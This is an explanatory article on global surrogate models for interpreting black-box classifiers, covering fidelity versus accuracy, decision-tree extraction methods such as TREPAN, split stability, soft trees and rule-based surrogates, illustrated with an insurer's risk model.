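# Global surrogate explanations of complex models, and how a non-expert reviewer can examine particular areas in depth

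## What a global surrogate is and why a reviewer would use one

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules, that an analyst trains to imitate a complex model so that people can see roughly how the complex one behaves. The people who need it are often not engineers. For example, a manager at an insurance company may have to approve a model that sorts thousands of car insurance applicants into high and low risk. The model may combine hundreds of decision trees or pass each applicant's details through many layers of weighted sums, and a full printout wouldn't help the manager understand it. People call such a model a black box because the manager can see the inputs (age, car, postcode, past claims) and the output (high or low), but not the steps between them.

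We call the complex model the original model and its simple imitation the surrogate. The manager is the reviewer, the person who must judge the original model without being an expert in machine learning.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons to look inside a model even if it predicts well. Users want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they trust it, especially where people must rely on it, as in medical diagnosis. Scientists may find relationships in a model that they had missed in the data. And sometimes a person needs an explanation of a particular case. The first reason matters most to someone who has to sign an approval. The manager wants to know whether postcode counts for more than driving record, and whether the model treats young drivers in a way the company could defend.

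A surrogate can answer questions like these, but only about the model. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) compares surrogates with toy models in science, which are drastically simplified to help people understand something complicated. Unlike those toy models, a surrogate represents another model rather than part of the world. If the surrogate tree splits first on postcode, the manager learns something about how the original model sorts applicants, but not whether drivers in those postcodes really have more accidents.

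### The basic recipe

To build a surrogate, an analyst needs query access to the original model, meaning the ability to give it chosen inputs and see its outputs. The analyst doesn't need to know how the model works internally. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect inputs of the kind the original model will have to handle, say 20,000 past applications. The true outcomes (who later made a claim) are not necessary.
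2. Run every application through the original model and record its output.
3. Train a readable model on these pairs, with the recorded outputs standing where the true outcomes would normally stand.
4. Take fresh applications that played no part in step 3, run them through both models, and check how often the two outputs agree.

Step 3 is the only unusual step, and in practice it is a very small change. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying decision trees, shows it in a few lines of code that train a neural network, collect its predicted labels, and give them to a tree-learning program in place of the original labels. A reviewer can read the tree in that example in a minute. It is at most three levels deep, so it applies at most three tests to any input and sorts all inputs into at most eight groups.

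Step 4 uses fresh inputs because a flexible tree can memorise the cases it trained on and still get new ones wrong. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) addresses the same problem earlier, with an algorithm that keeps drawing new training inputs while it builds the tree. This requires live query access to the model, which a supplier may refuse, providing only a log of past decisions. The analyst can still follow the recipe by training on one part of the log and checking on the rest, but cannot find out what the model would have done with an applicant who is not in it.

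There is an obvious tension in step 3. A bigger tree can follow the original model more closely, and a bigger tree is harder to read. Most methods settle the matter, openly or not, by solving some version of one problem, which Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write in a general form (with h where f stands here):

minimise L(g, f) + λR(g), over all g in G

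Here f is the original model and g is a candidate surrogate. G is the family of models that the analyst considers readable, for instance all decision trees that use the applicant's details as they appear on the form. L(g, f) measures how much g's outputs differ from f's, so a small L means a close imitation. R(g) measures how complicated g is, perhaps by counting its leaves, the end points where a tree gives its answer. The number λ (lambda) sets how much extra mismatch the analyst will accept for a simpler model.

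Suppose a tree's score is L + λR, where L is the share of applications on which it disagrees with the original model, R is its number of leaves, and a lower score is better. One tree has 4 leaves and disagrees on 12% of applications; another has 20 leaves and disagrees on 6%. With λ = 0.005, the small tree scores 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 and the large one 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, so the small tree is preferred. With λ = 0.001, the scores are 0.124 and 0.08, so the large tree is preferred. The preferred tree changes even though the original model does not, because λ reflects a judgement about how much the reviewer can be expected to read. An analyst who picks λ, or more often just caps the size of the tree, makes that judgement for the reviewer.

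An exact copy of the model can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Vidal and Ferry distinguish approximate surrogates, which need only agree with the original model on a finite set of inputs, from faithful ones, which must give the same output everywhere in the domain of interest. They report an exact method for tree ensembles (models that pool the votes of many trees), which compiles the ensemble into the smallest single tree that behaves identically. Finding that tree is computationally hard, and it may still be far too big to read. The surrogates that reviewers see are nearly always approximate.

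### Fidelity and accuracy

The formula above does not include the true outcomes. People often confuse fidelity with accuracy because both are percentages that can describe the same surrogate. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the original model's outputs on stated data, while accuracy is how closely a model's outputs agree with what really happened.

A surrogate's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the model, can differ from its accuracy, which is how often it is correct. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik trained neural networks on four tasks and used their algorithm, TREPAN, to extract a decision tree from each network. One task was to diagnose heart disease from the records of 303 patients. On patients held back for testing, the tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the time and was correct 81.8%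 of the time. The network was correct 84.5% of the time.

The "94%" on the report is the share of patients for whom the tree and the network agreed, and it would be a serious mistake to read it as the share of correct diagnoses. The tree was wrong for 18.2% of patients but differed from the network on only 5.9%, so both gave the same wrong answer for at least 12% of patients. A good surrogate should reproduce the model's errors, which are among the most useful things for a reviewer to see.

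Fidelity can also be lower than accuracy. On another of the four tasks, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the extracted tree matched the true answer for 87.6% of the test examples but matched the network's answer for only 85.7%.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that it is sometimes impossible to raise both accuracy and fidelity. When the network gets a case wrong, extracted rules that copy it lose accuracy, and rules that give the right answer lose fidelity. Zhou argued that the choice between them depends on what the rules are for. Someone who wants an accurate and readable model to use in place of the network should care about accuracy and can ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should do the reverse, and should not be pleased if the rules turn out more accurate than the network, since such rules no longer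 describe how it behaves. The manager who must approve the original model needs to understand it, and so should care about fidelity.

A surrogate with high fidelity may still use different variables from the model to reach the same answers. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of making one kind of tree ensemble readable. They stress that training a surrogate on a model's predictions ensures only that its predictions are similar.

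### Global, regional and local explanations

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all the inputs it has to handle, which for the insurer means every applicant. A regional explanation covers a defined group, such as applicants under 25. A local explanation covers one decision, such as rating a particular applicant as high risk, or inputs very close to one case. *Local surrogate interpretable model* (Pastor, 2024) calls these three scopes global, subgroup and individual. An explanation's coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies.

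The same steps work at every level, but the inputs in step 1 differ. For a regional surrogate, the analyst collects only applicants under 25. For a local surrogate, *ReasonX* describes generating inputs similar to the case being explained, labelling them with the original model, and training the tree on them. The resulting local explanation holds only for that case.

Reviewers still need the narrower levels because a global surrogate covers everybody with one short description. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes, which are parts of the data where the original model follows a different pattern, and advises analysts to flag the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. A high overall agreement rate can hide such a region. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the original model on 95% of 20,000 applications, and 1,000 of the applicants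 are under 25. The two models disagree on the remaining 5%, which is also 1,000 applications. Those could all come from the applicants under 25, in which case the surrogate would be wrong about how the original model treats every young driver.

So a reviewer who finds something odd or important in the global explanation has to be able to examine a region more closely, and then single decisions. This process is called drill-down. The global surrogate helps the reviewer choose where to look, but reading it does not complete the inspection.

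### Origins and near relatives

The idea predates the current interest in explaining AI. Zhou traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems on top of neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted logical rules from a simple network to explain its inferences. A small field of rule extraction followed in the 1990s. Some methods read rules off a network's internal units one at a time. Thrun proposed extracting if-then rules by propagating ranges of values through the network instead. TREPAN only queried the network, so Craven and Shavlik noted that the same algorithm could extract trees from other opaque systems. Modern global surrogates descend from TREPAN's approach.

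Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) used the same technique for another purpose. They compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models meant for devices with little computing power, such as hearing aids. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed the idea further and named it distillation. The small model learns from the large model's probabilities as well as its final answers, because the probabilities carry extra information. For example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. In a speech-recognition test, ten networks together classified 61.1% of short slices of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network trained in the ordinary way and 60.8% for a single network distilled from the ten.

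That result is excellent for a company trying to reduce its computing bill, but it doesn't help a reviewer, because the distilled network has about 85 million adjustable numbers and is as unreadable as any of the ten. Distillation to save computation aims for a small model that performs well, while distillation for readability aims for one that a person can follow, which may perform much worse. The two goals also call for different training. Hinton and colleagues found it helpful to train the small model on the true answers too, so that where it can't match the large model exactly, it errs towards the truth. In a surrogate for a reviewer, this would hide some of the original model's mistakes.

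Engineers use the word "surrogate" differently, to mean a fast approximation of a slow simulation. Simulating the air flow around a wing once can take hours or days, so an engineer who wants to compare thousands of wing shapes simulates a few and fits an approximation to the results. The approximation has to be fast and close to the simulation, but people don't need to be able to read it.

A reviewer can most easily mistake a readable model trained directly on true outcomes for a surrogate, because the two can look identical on paper. Both may be trees with eight leaves, for example. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* compares three models using French motor insurance policies. The first is a traditional generalised linear model, a formula built on a weighted sum that actuaries have long known how to read. The second is a large ensemble of trees, and the third is another generalised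 linear model that serves as a surrogate for the ensemble. The first model can set prices itself, in which case its formula is a full account of how it does so. A reviewer uses the third to describe the ensemble, which sets the prices whether or not the description is right.

On some problems, a company should use a readable model instead of a black box. On others, Craven argued, the black box predicts better. On the heart-disease task, for example, a standard decision tree trained directly on the patients' true diagnoses was right for 71.0% of test patients, against 84.5% for the network. A gap that large is a reason to keep the network and read a surrogate of it. If the gap were one point, a manager could approve the tree and would not need a surrogate.

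## Extracting a decision tree from a trained model

Decision trees are an old and common choice of surrogate for a black-box model, because a reviewer can follow one applicant from the top of the tree to a leaf, one question at a time. The difficulty is that the lower branches are based on far fewer cases than the top, and the main extraction algorithms differ mostly in how they deal with this.

### How a tree chooses a split

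The usual program is CART (classification and regression trees), which dates from 1984. It starts with all the cases in one group and finds the yes-or-no question that best separates those the original model rated high from those it rated low. It repeats this for each resulting group until the group has only one label or is too small to split, or the tree reaches a size limit.

To compare questions, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The common one is the Gini impurity:

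Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²)

Here p₁ to p_k are the shares of the group that carry each of the k labels. A group with one label has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two labels has 0.5. The Gini gain of a split is the impurity before it minus the average impurity after it, weighted by the sizes of the two new groups:

gain = Gini(parent) − (n_left / n) × Gini(left) − (n_right / n) × Gini(right)

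Suppose the insurer's original model rates 1,000 applicants, 400 of them high risk and 600 low. The impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. The question "Under 25?" makes one group of 200 applicants, with 160 high ratings, and another of 800, with 240. Their impurities are 0.32 and 0.42, and the weighted average is 0.40, so the gain is 0.08. The question "Any claim in the past three years?" makes two groups of 500, one with 350 high ratings and one with 50. Their impurities are 0.42 and 0.18, and the weighted average is 0.30, so the gain is 0.18. CART splits on past claims because that question has the larger gain.

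All the labels in this calculation are the original model's ratings, not true outcomes.

CART is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step without checking whether a slightly worse one would allow better splits later. Vidal and Ferry point out that analysts could instead build surrogates with existing solvers for optimal trees. CART can also favour variables with many possible cut-off points, as Mairhöfer and colleagues note, because each cut-off is another chance to produce the best split. Age in years has dozens of possible cut-offs and "owns a garage" has one, so if CART narrowly prefers age at some split, that is weak evidence that the model relies more on age. A variant called CTree reduces this bias by testing which variable is most clearly associated with the model's outputs before choosing a cut-off.

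### Why the lower branches run short

Every split leaves less data in each group for choosing the next question. If 20,000 past applications split evenly at each level, only about 20 remain in each group after ten levels, and a question chosen from 20 applicants depends largely on chance. Frosst and Hinton (2017) explain in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the tree's depth.

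An analyst who can query the original model can invent as many new applicants as the tree needs and use the model to label them, whereas someone training a tree on true outcomes has to collect more real cases. The invented applicants must belong to the branch being split and should resemble real ones. For example, to choose a split for drivers under 25 with a past claim, the analyst needs to invent realistic drivers who are under 25 and have a past claim.

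### TREPAN

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1996 algorithm, queries the neural network, called the oracle, throughout tree construction. It passes each branch the list of conditions that lead there, then generates inputs that meet those conditions, drawing each feature at random from its values in the training data. In the published experiments, TREPAN used a combined total of at least 1,000 real and generated cases to choose each split.

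The algorithm also decides which branch to work on next. Many tree programs finish one branch before they start another, which wastes effort if the tree has a size limit. TREPAN gives each unfinished branch n a score:

score(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is how often the tree already agrees with the network there. TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying its reach by one minus its fidelity. A branch that 30% of applicants reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.03. A branch that 8% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. The experiments limited the tree to 15 questions, and this order puts them where they remove the most disagreement.

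An ordinary split tests one feature, but TREPAN can also use an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For the insurer, a split might be "at least 2 of: under 25, a claim in the past three years, a sports car". An ordinary tree needs several splits to do the same. TREPAN builds such a test by starting with the best single condition and adding others one at a time, either raising m or leaving it unchanged, as long as the split improves.

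This made the trees much shorter. In recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, a standard program trained on the true labels grew a tree with 155 internal nodes, each holding one question. TREPAN's tree had 10 and agreed with the network on 92.4% of test cases. But an m-of-n question takes longer to read than a simple one. When Craven and Shavlik counted every condition separately, TREPAN's tree for the heart-disease data was slightly longer than the standard one, at 20.8 conditions against 17.5. A reviewer may reasonably prefer more but simpler questions. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed combinations of trees and neural networks, report that m-of-n splits made TREPAN hard to apply to data with many features, and that several later methods returned to ordinary splits but still queried the network.

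### Born-again trees

Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, and Nong Shang published a related method in the same year as TREPAN. According to Vidal and Schiffer in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), they used an ensemble of trees to create a new data set and then built a single tree from it, with an accuracy close to the ensemble's. They called the result a born-again tree. (Vidal and Schiffer reused the name for their exact single-tree copies of ensembles.)

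The weakness is again at the bottom of the tree. Bastani and colleagues explain that the born-again method uses rejection sampling, generating inputs for the whole population and discarding those outside the branch being built. Near the top this takes little computation, but for a branch that one applicant in 1,000 reaches, the analyst has to generate about a million applicants to keep 1,000. In practice the method generates far fewer, so the deep branches have almost as little data as before.

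### Sampling inside each branch

Bastani and colleagues avoid the waste by generating only inputs that already satisfy the branch's conditions. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the real inputs, which describes the population as a blend of clusters. Each cluster has a weight and, for every feature, a bell curve with its own centre and spread. They assume that features vary independently within a cluster, which makes the next step easy.

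Suppose the insurer's applicants form two clusters. Young drivers make up 30%, with a mean age of 22 and a standard deviation of 3 years, and older drivers make up 70%, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. The algorithm must generate new cases for the branch "age at most 25". About 84% of the young cluster and 2.3% of the older one fall below 25. Multiplying these shares by the cluster weights gives 0.252 and 0.016, so 94% of the cases in this branch should come from the young cluster and 6% from the older one. The algorithm picks a cluster with those odds, then draws an age from the part of its bell curve below 25 and the other features in the same way, so it doesn't have to discard any cases, however deep the branch is.

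The paper also proves that, with enough samples per branch, the extracted tree gets arbitrarily close to an ideal greedy tree, the one CART would grow given the full input distribution and the model's output for every input. The proof assumes that no two splits are exactly tied. The guarantee covers sampling error, but an ideal greedy tree with 16 leaves can still describe a complicated model poorly.

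To see how much the sampling helps, Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees fitted to the same models' outputs on the original training inputs alone. The scores below measure how closely each tree matches the original model, not the true outcomes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the tree flags most of the cases that the model flags and few others. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the tree's predictions and the model's, so lower is better, and its size depends on the units of each task.

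| Task | Original model | Measure | Extracted tree | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | neural network | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel use | forest | squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 |
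| Car fuel use | neural network | squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | forest | squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | neural network | squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Mountain car (control) | control policy | agreement | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pendulum (control) | control policy | squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

The new method won all twelve comparisons, though several margins were tiny. Among the medical tasks, the margin was largest for the prostate cancer forest, where the data covered only 97 patients. This roughly fits the idea that the benefit comes from extra data. An analyst with plenty of real records and a small tree may gain little from synthetic records.

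### The diabetes model

The main test case in the same study was a random forest (an ensemble of trees, each trained on a random part of the data) that predicted whether patients had a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The data covered 578 patients of one healthcare provider, 404 for training and 174 for testing, with 384 features, mostly diagnosis codes and prescriptions. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 of 0.24 against the true diagnoses. A tree can still be extracted from a weak model, and arguably reviewers most need to examine weak models. At every tree size tested, the new method's trees matched the forest's predictions more closely than CART trees or born-again trees did.

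Bastani and colleagues also tested whether their method produces the same tree each time. They extracted ten trees from the forest with their method and ten with the born-again trees method, then calculated the share of corresponding nodes that had the same feature and cut-off in each pair of trees from the same method. With 2,000 samples per node, the average share was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000, it was 0.67 and 0.25. The extra samples barely helped the born-again trees because so few of them reached the lower branches. Even with their method and 20,000 samples per node, about a third of the nodes differed from one run to the next, and a manager who had seen only one tree couldn't tell which nodes those were.

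46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a 31-node tree and a rule list, a series of if-then rules read in order. Both described the same forest. The students did better with the tree overall, although it was much larger. The widest reported gap was on a question that required them to work out that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree. A tree visibly separates the patients on a branch from the rest, whereas readers of a rule list have to keep in mind that each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed.

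These students could all program, so a manager might find both formats harder. The questions also tested whether people could read the surrogate, not whether they understood the forest. Bastani and colleagues worked out the forest's own answers to four of the five diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rule list's matched on three.

Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree also classified those with any of several diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection, as low risk, and those with none of them as high risk. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known relationship with diabetes, and suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The records were consistent with this explanation, since patients in the same group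 with no previous visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one.

A hospital that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care could do real harm, since it would withdraw help from people whose risk was low because they had been getting it. Ranking features by their overall influence on the forest did not reveal the problem, because the effect exists only in a subgroup. None of the features in that branch was among the top 40. Across all patients, abdominal pain had a very slight positive correlation with high risk (0.008), but among those over 50 with high cholesterol, the correlation was negative (−0.098). The researchers confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data, so it was not an artifact of the tree.

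A small extracted tree can reveal that a model uses an invalid feature, but a feature's absence from the tree doesn't prove that the model ignores it. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), includes an experiment that shows each. In the first, a forest had to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and the researchers deliberately included the time until the cancer returned among its inputs. That feature showed up in all ten extracted trees, even though each had only seven nodes. In the second, on student grades, gender appeared in seven of ten trees. The average effect of gender was 0.49 points on a 20-point scale for the forests behind those seven trees and 0.25 points for the other three, so gender still affected the predictions of forests whose trees did not include it.

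### When the same splits come back

If a tree changes each time the analyst draws new synthetic cases, its structure partly depends on which cases were drawn. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) presents an algorithm that tests for this at each node. It compares the best split with each rival and estimates the probability that the rival would score higher on a fresh sample. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit, such as 10%, the algorithm generates more cases and repeats the comparison.

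The number of cases it needs depends on how close the contest is. If n cases leave a probability p that the order would reverse, and the analyst will accept only α, then the required number is roughly

n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_α is the point on the standard normal curve with a share α of the area above it, and Z_p likewise for p. With 10,000 cases, a 30% chance of reversal and a limit of 10%, this gives 10,000 × (1.28 / 0.52)², or about 60,000 cases. When two splits are nearly equal, p is close to 50%, Z_p is close to zero, and the number explodes.

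Such near-ties occurred even in a simulation with only five variables, where Zhou and colleagues extracted 100 trees from one fixed forest. They got the same five-level structure every time only when they allowed up to a million synthetic cases at a node. Yet the trees' agreement with the forest averaged about 95% and hardly improved when the cap rose from 10,000 cases to a million. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether a tree's structure is stable. On real data from an 88-question depression screening survey, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree with up to 500,000 synthetic cases per split.

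Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, prove that a split becomes stable as the synthetic sample grows if there is a single best split, the analyst draws the synthetic inputs uniformly at random over the range of the data, and the program searches greedily. For samples of ordinary size, they measure how often repeated draws lead to a split on the same variable and, once the variable is fixed, how tightly the cut-offs cluster. If repeated trees always split on age but the cut-off varies between 24 and 26, that is a much smaller problem than if some of them split on postcode instead.

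Instability also spreads down the tree. If the first cut-off moves a little, different cases reach the second split, its cut-off moves further, and a few levels down even the variable may change. To reduce this instability, Lu and Lee repeat each split about 100 times on fresh draws and keep the most common result. Because this is slow, they do it only for the few splits near the top that people will read. An ordinary program grows large subtrees below those splits to keep the predictions close to the original model's. The reader gets a short, stable tree but does not see the subtrees that provide much of the fidelity.

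Both papers hold the original model fixed and vary only the synthetic cases. If the insurer retrains its model on new claims next year, even a perfectly stable extraction method may produce a different tree, and the difference could reflect a real change in the model.

### Applicants who could not exist

TREPAN draws each feature of its made-up cases separately, so it can create an 18-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. The original model will still rate this applicant, but the rating is unreliable because the case is far from anything in the model's training data. The tree may then use one of its few questions to describe how the model rates applicants who cannot exist.

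Bastani's mixture of Gaussians reduces the problem, because ages and years of experience from the same cluster roughly fit together, but it doesn't remove it, because the features are still independent within each cluster. Zhou and colleagues stay closer to the data by adding a little random noise to real records, and for each lower branch they use only the records that reached it. Lu and Lee need uniform sampling for their proof, and it covers every combination within the range of the data, whether or not that combination occurs.

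The effect appears in Lu and Lee's example, a forest that predicted house prices in Boston from 506 records. One branch of the tree predicted a price of about $25,500 for a house with seven or more rooms in a poorer area, less than for a smaller house in a richer area. Only 1.2% of the real records fell in that branch, and Lu and Lee caution that such a bargain would be very rare. In a tree for a second model of the same prices, two branches contained no real houses, and Lu and Lee advise ignoring those branches.

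They print the share of real records on each node, which is easy to do and would help any reviewer. If a leaf holds 38% of real applicants, it describes company practice. The manager can skip a leaf with no real applicants, which only shows how the original model treats fictional people, unless people like them might start to apply.

### Soft decision trees

An ordinary tree sends each case left or right. Frosst and Hinton built a soft tree, in which every node gives a probability of going right:

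p(x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight for each input, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the probabilities change smoothly, the program can adjust all the nodes together instead of choosing one split at a time. Li and colleagues note that in an ordinary tree, a case sent down the wrong branch can never get back to the right one, a weakness that a soft tree avoids.

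Frosst and Hinton tested soft decision trees on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A soft tree with eight levels classified 94.45% of test images correctly when it learned from the true labels. When it learned from a mix of the true labels and a neural network's predictions, it reached 96.76%, about halfway to the network's 99.21%. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to the network. On another task, recognising letters from numerical measurements, the soft tree got 81.0% right, while the networks it learned from got 95.9%.

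A soft tree is harder to read than an ordinary one because each node uses every input, so "Under 25?" becomes a weighted sum of age, postcode, car value and everything else on the form. This is manageable for images, because a person can view a node's weights as a picture. One node in the digit tree detects the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. An insurer's manager would have to read a column of weights at each of eight levels to follow a single decision, even if the tree used only its most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but then the explanation of one case involves every node in the tree. For someone without technical training, a soft tree fitted to tabular data is hardly easier to understand than the black box.

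### Tree extraction in 2025 and 2026

When Mairhöfer and colleagues compared their 12 methods on random forests, the simple approach of fitting plain CART or CTree to the forest's predictions was still a useful alternative to the best method for classification. For numerical predictions, the best all-round method put a small formula in each leaf. The comparison did not include TREPAN or Bastani's algorithm, so it does not show how much synthetic sampling would have helped.

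In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) tried to produce shorter trees on data where one class is rare by penalising errors on rare classes more heavily. On a credit data set, their method produced about 12 rules with 4 conditions each and agreed with a neural network on 87.5% of cases. An ordinary weighted tree needed 38 rules of about 7 conditions and agreed on 100%. The 100% is doubtful because the researchers built the surrogates from the networks' test data and appear to have scored them on the same cases, so a tree could score well by memorising them. The sizes they report for TREPAN also look wrong. The average is between 1,505 and 1,530 rules on all eight data sets, with almost the same spread each time, although the data sets differ greatly, a pattern that would result if a counter were not reset between runs.

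Much of the other new work extracts trees from systems that act step by step. In these systems, a tree that makes one wrong move can end up in a situation the original system never encountered. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also collects the situations the tree reaches and labels them with the original system's choices.

Size is the greater obstacle. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves and 18 levels matched a grid controller's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. Each tree in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) has about 1,800 internal nodes when its depth is 15, and about 4,200 when its depth is 20. The paper describes the trees' most frequent split features as an interpretable audit trail. A program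 can check trees this large, but people will not read them.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) trains a decision tree on the answers of a language model that supervises another system. To keep the tree small, the algorithm starts with short rules and lengthens one only when the language model gives an answer that contradicts it. It then adds the first feature on which the two conflicting cases differ. The system relies on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it more than once, and it sends every other case back to the language model.

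## Rule sets, feature curves and surrogates that compare two models

Every path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, so an analyst can rewrite a tree with eight leaves as eight rules without changing its predictions. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) shows a surrogate both as a diagram and as a table with one row per rule and one column per feature. Each row also gives the number of cases the rule covers and how often its prediction matches the original model's on those cases. A manager can scan the "age" column to find every rule that uses age, while in the diagram those rules may be scattered over several branches.

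A large surrogate still has many rules when it is shown as a table. On credit data from the American scoring company FICO, a tree with six levels matched one black-box model on 94% of cases and had 111 nodes, or about 56 rules. Matching the model on every case took 353 nodes, or about 177 rules. Di Castro and Bertini do not report a test on new cases.

Rules from a tree never overlap, and together they cover every applicant. Many algorithms learn rules directly instead. These rules can be shorter, but the analyst has to decide what happens when two rules apply to one applicant, or none does.

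### Rule lists

A rule list settles conflicts by order, because the first rule that fits the applicant gives the answer. A list that imitates the insurer's model might look like this:

1. If the applicant is under 25 and has had a claim in the past three years, high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a garage, low risk.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant drives a sports car, high risk.
4. Otherwise, low risk.

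A 22-year-old with a recent claim and a garage fits rules 1 and 2, and rule 1 takes precedence. Rule 4 is the default, which applies to anyone who fits none of the others.

*Decision Rules*, a textbook chapter, describes sequential covering, a common way to learn such a list. The algorithm finds a good rule for some of the cases, removes every case the rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest. Each rule therefore applies only to cases that the earlier rules don't cover. A manager who reads rule 3 alone will think that the model rates sports-car drivers as high risk, although the list rates most of those with a garage as low risk.

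*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) shows that the real reason for a list's answer can be hard to state. For a 40-year-old with a sports car and no garage, the reason is "sports car and no garage". To find it, the reader has to consider rule 2, which would have given the opposite answer, but can ignore rule 1, which would have given the same one. In one of the paper's examples, a seven-line list, the rule that gives the answer has three conditions, but one is unnecessary and the full reason needs another that the rule doesn't mention. A manager can work through four lines by hand, but probably not forty. The paper also proves that deciding whether any change to a person's details would change a list's answer is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every long list.

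The default rule has a different weakness, because it can leave the most common outcome unexplained. With several possible outcomes, sequential covering usually starts with the rarest and makes the most common one the default. If the insurer rates most people as low risk, the list may explain only the high ratings.

### Rule sets

A rule set has no order, so a reader can take each rule on its own. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, proposed the form for this reason. The conflicts come back, however. Suppose a set has two rules:

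- If under 25 with a claim in the past three years, high risk.
- If the applicant has a garage and drives less than 5,000 miles a year, low risk.

A 22-year-old with a recent claim, a garage and a low mileage fits both. A 40-year-old with no claims and no garage fits neither.

Some methods let the rules vote, perhaps giving more weight to the more reliable ones. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) uses rule sets as surrogates and instead applies the rule that agrees more often with the original model. If the first rule agrees on 91% of the applicants it covers and the second on 88%, the 22-year-old gets "high". An applicant who fits no rule gets the answer the original model gave most often to such people in the training data.

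These fixes produce an answer, but someone who reads the second rule still expects "low" for the 22-year-old. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore try to avoid conflicts between rules. Their algorithm scores sets of rules drawn from a large pool of candidates. A set scores higher if it covers more cases, and lower for every disagreement with the original model, every case that two rules share and every extra condition. The analyst sets the weight of each factor and limits the number of rules and their length. The rules have two levels, and a user can choose the features for the outer one. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the algorithm searches for a good one, which is guaranteed only to reach about a fifth of the best possible score.

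The share of cases that the rules cover needs checking. If the two rules above cover 3,000 and 5,000 of 20,000 applicants and share 400, together they cover 7,600, or 38%. The other 62% get the default answer. If most of those people are low risk, the default may usually match the original model without showing the manager why the model gave those answers. Unlike the original model, a surrogate doesn't have to give an answer for everyone, so the analyst could leave those cases blank and report how many there are.

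Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that two rules that never conflict in past records can still conflict for a new applicant, so testing for overlap on those records is not enough either. In 2023 they knew of no method that guarantees exactly one answer for every possible case.

### Additive surrogates and their curves

Rules cut features into blocks, which is awkward if the original model's risk score falls gradually between the ages of 18 and 40. An additive surrogate shows gradual effects better. It has the form

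g(x) = b + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

Here b is a starting score, x_j is the value of feature j, and h_j(x_j) is the number of points that this value adds or takes away. The manager sees one curve per feature. For age, the horizontal axis runs from 18 to 90 and the curve's height shows the points for each age. To score an applicant, the manager reads one height off each curve and adds them to b.

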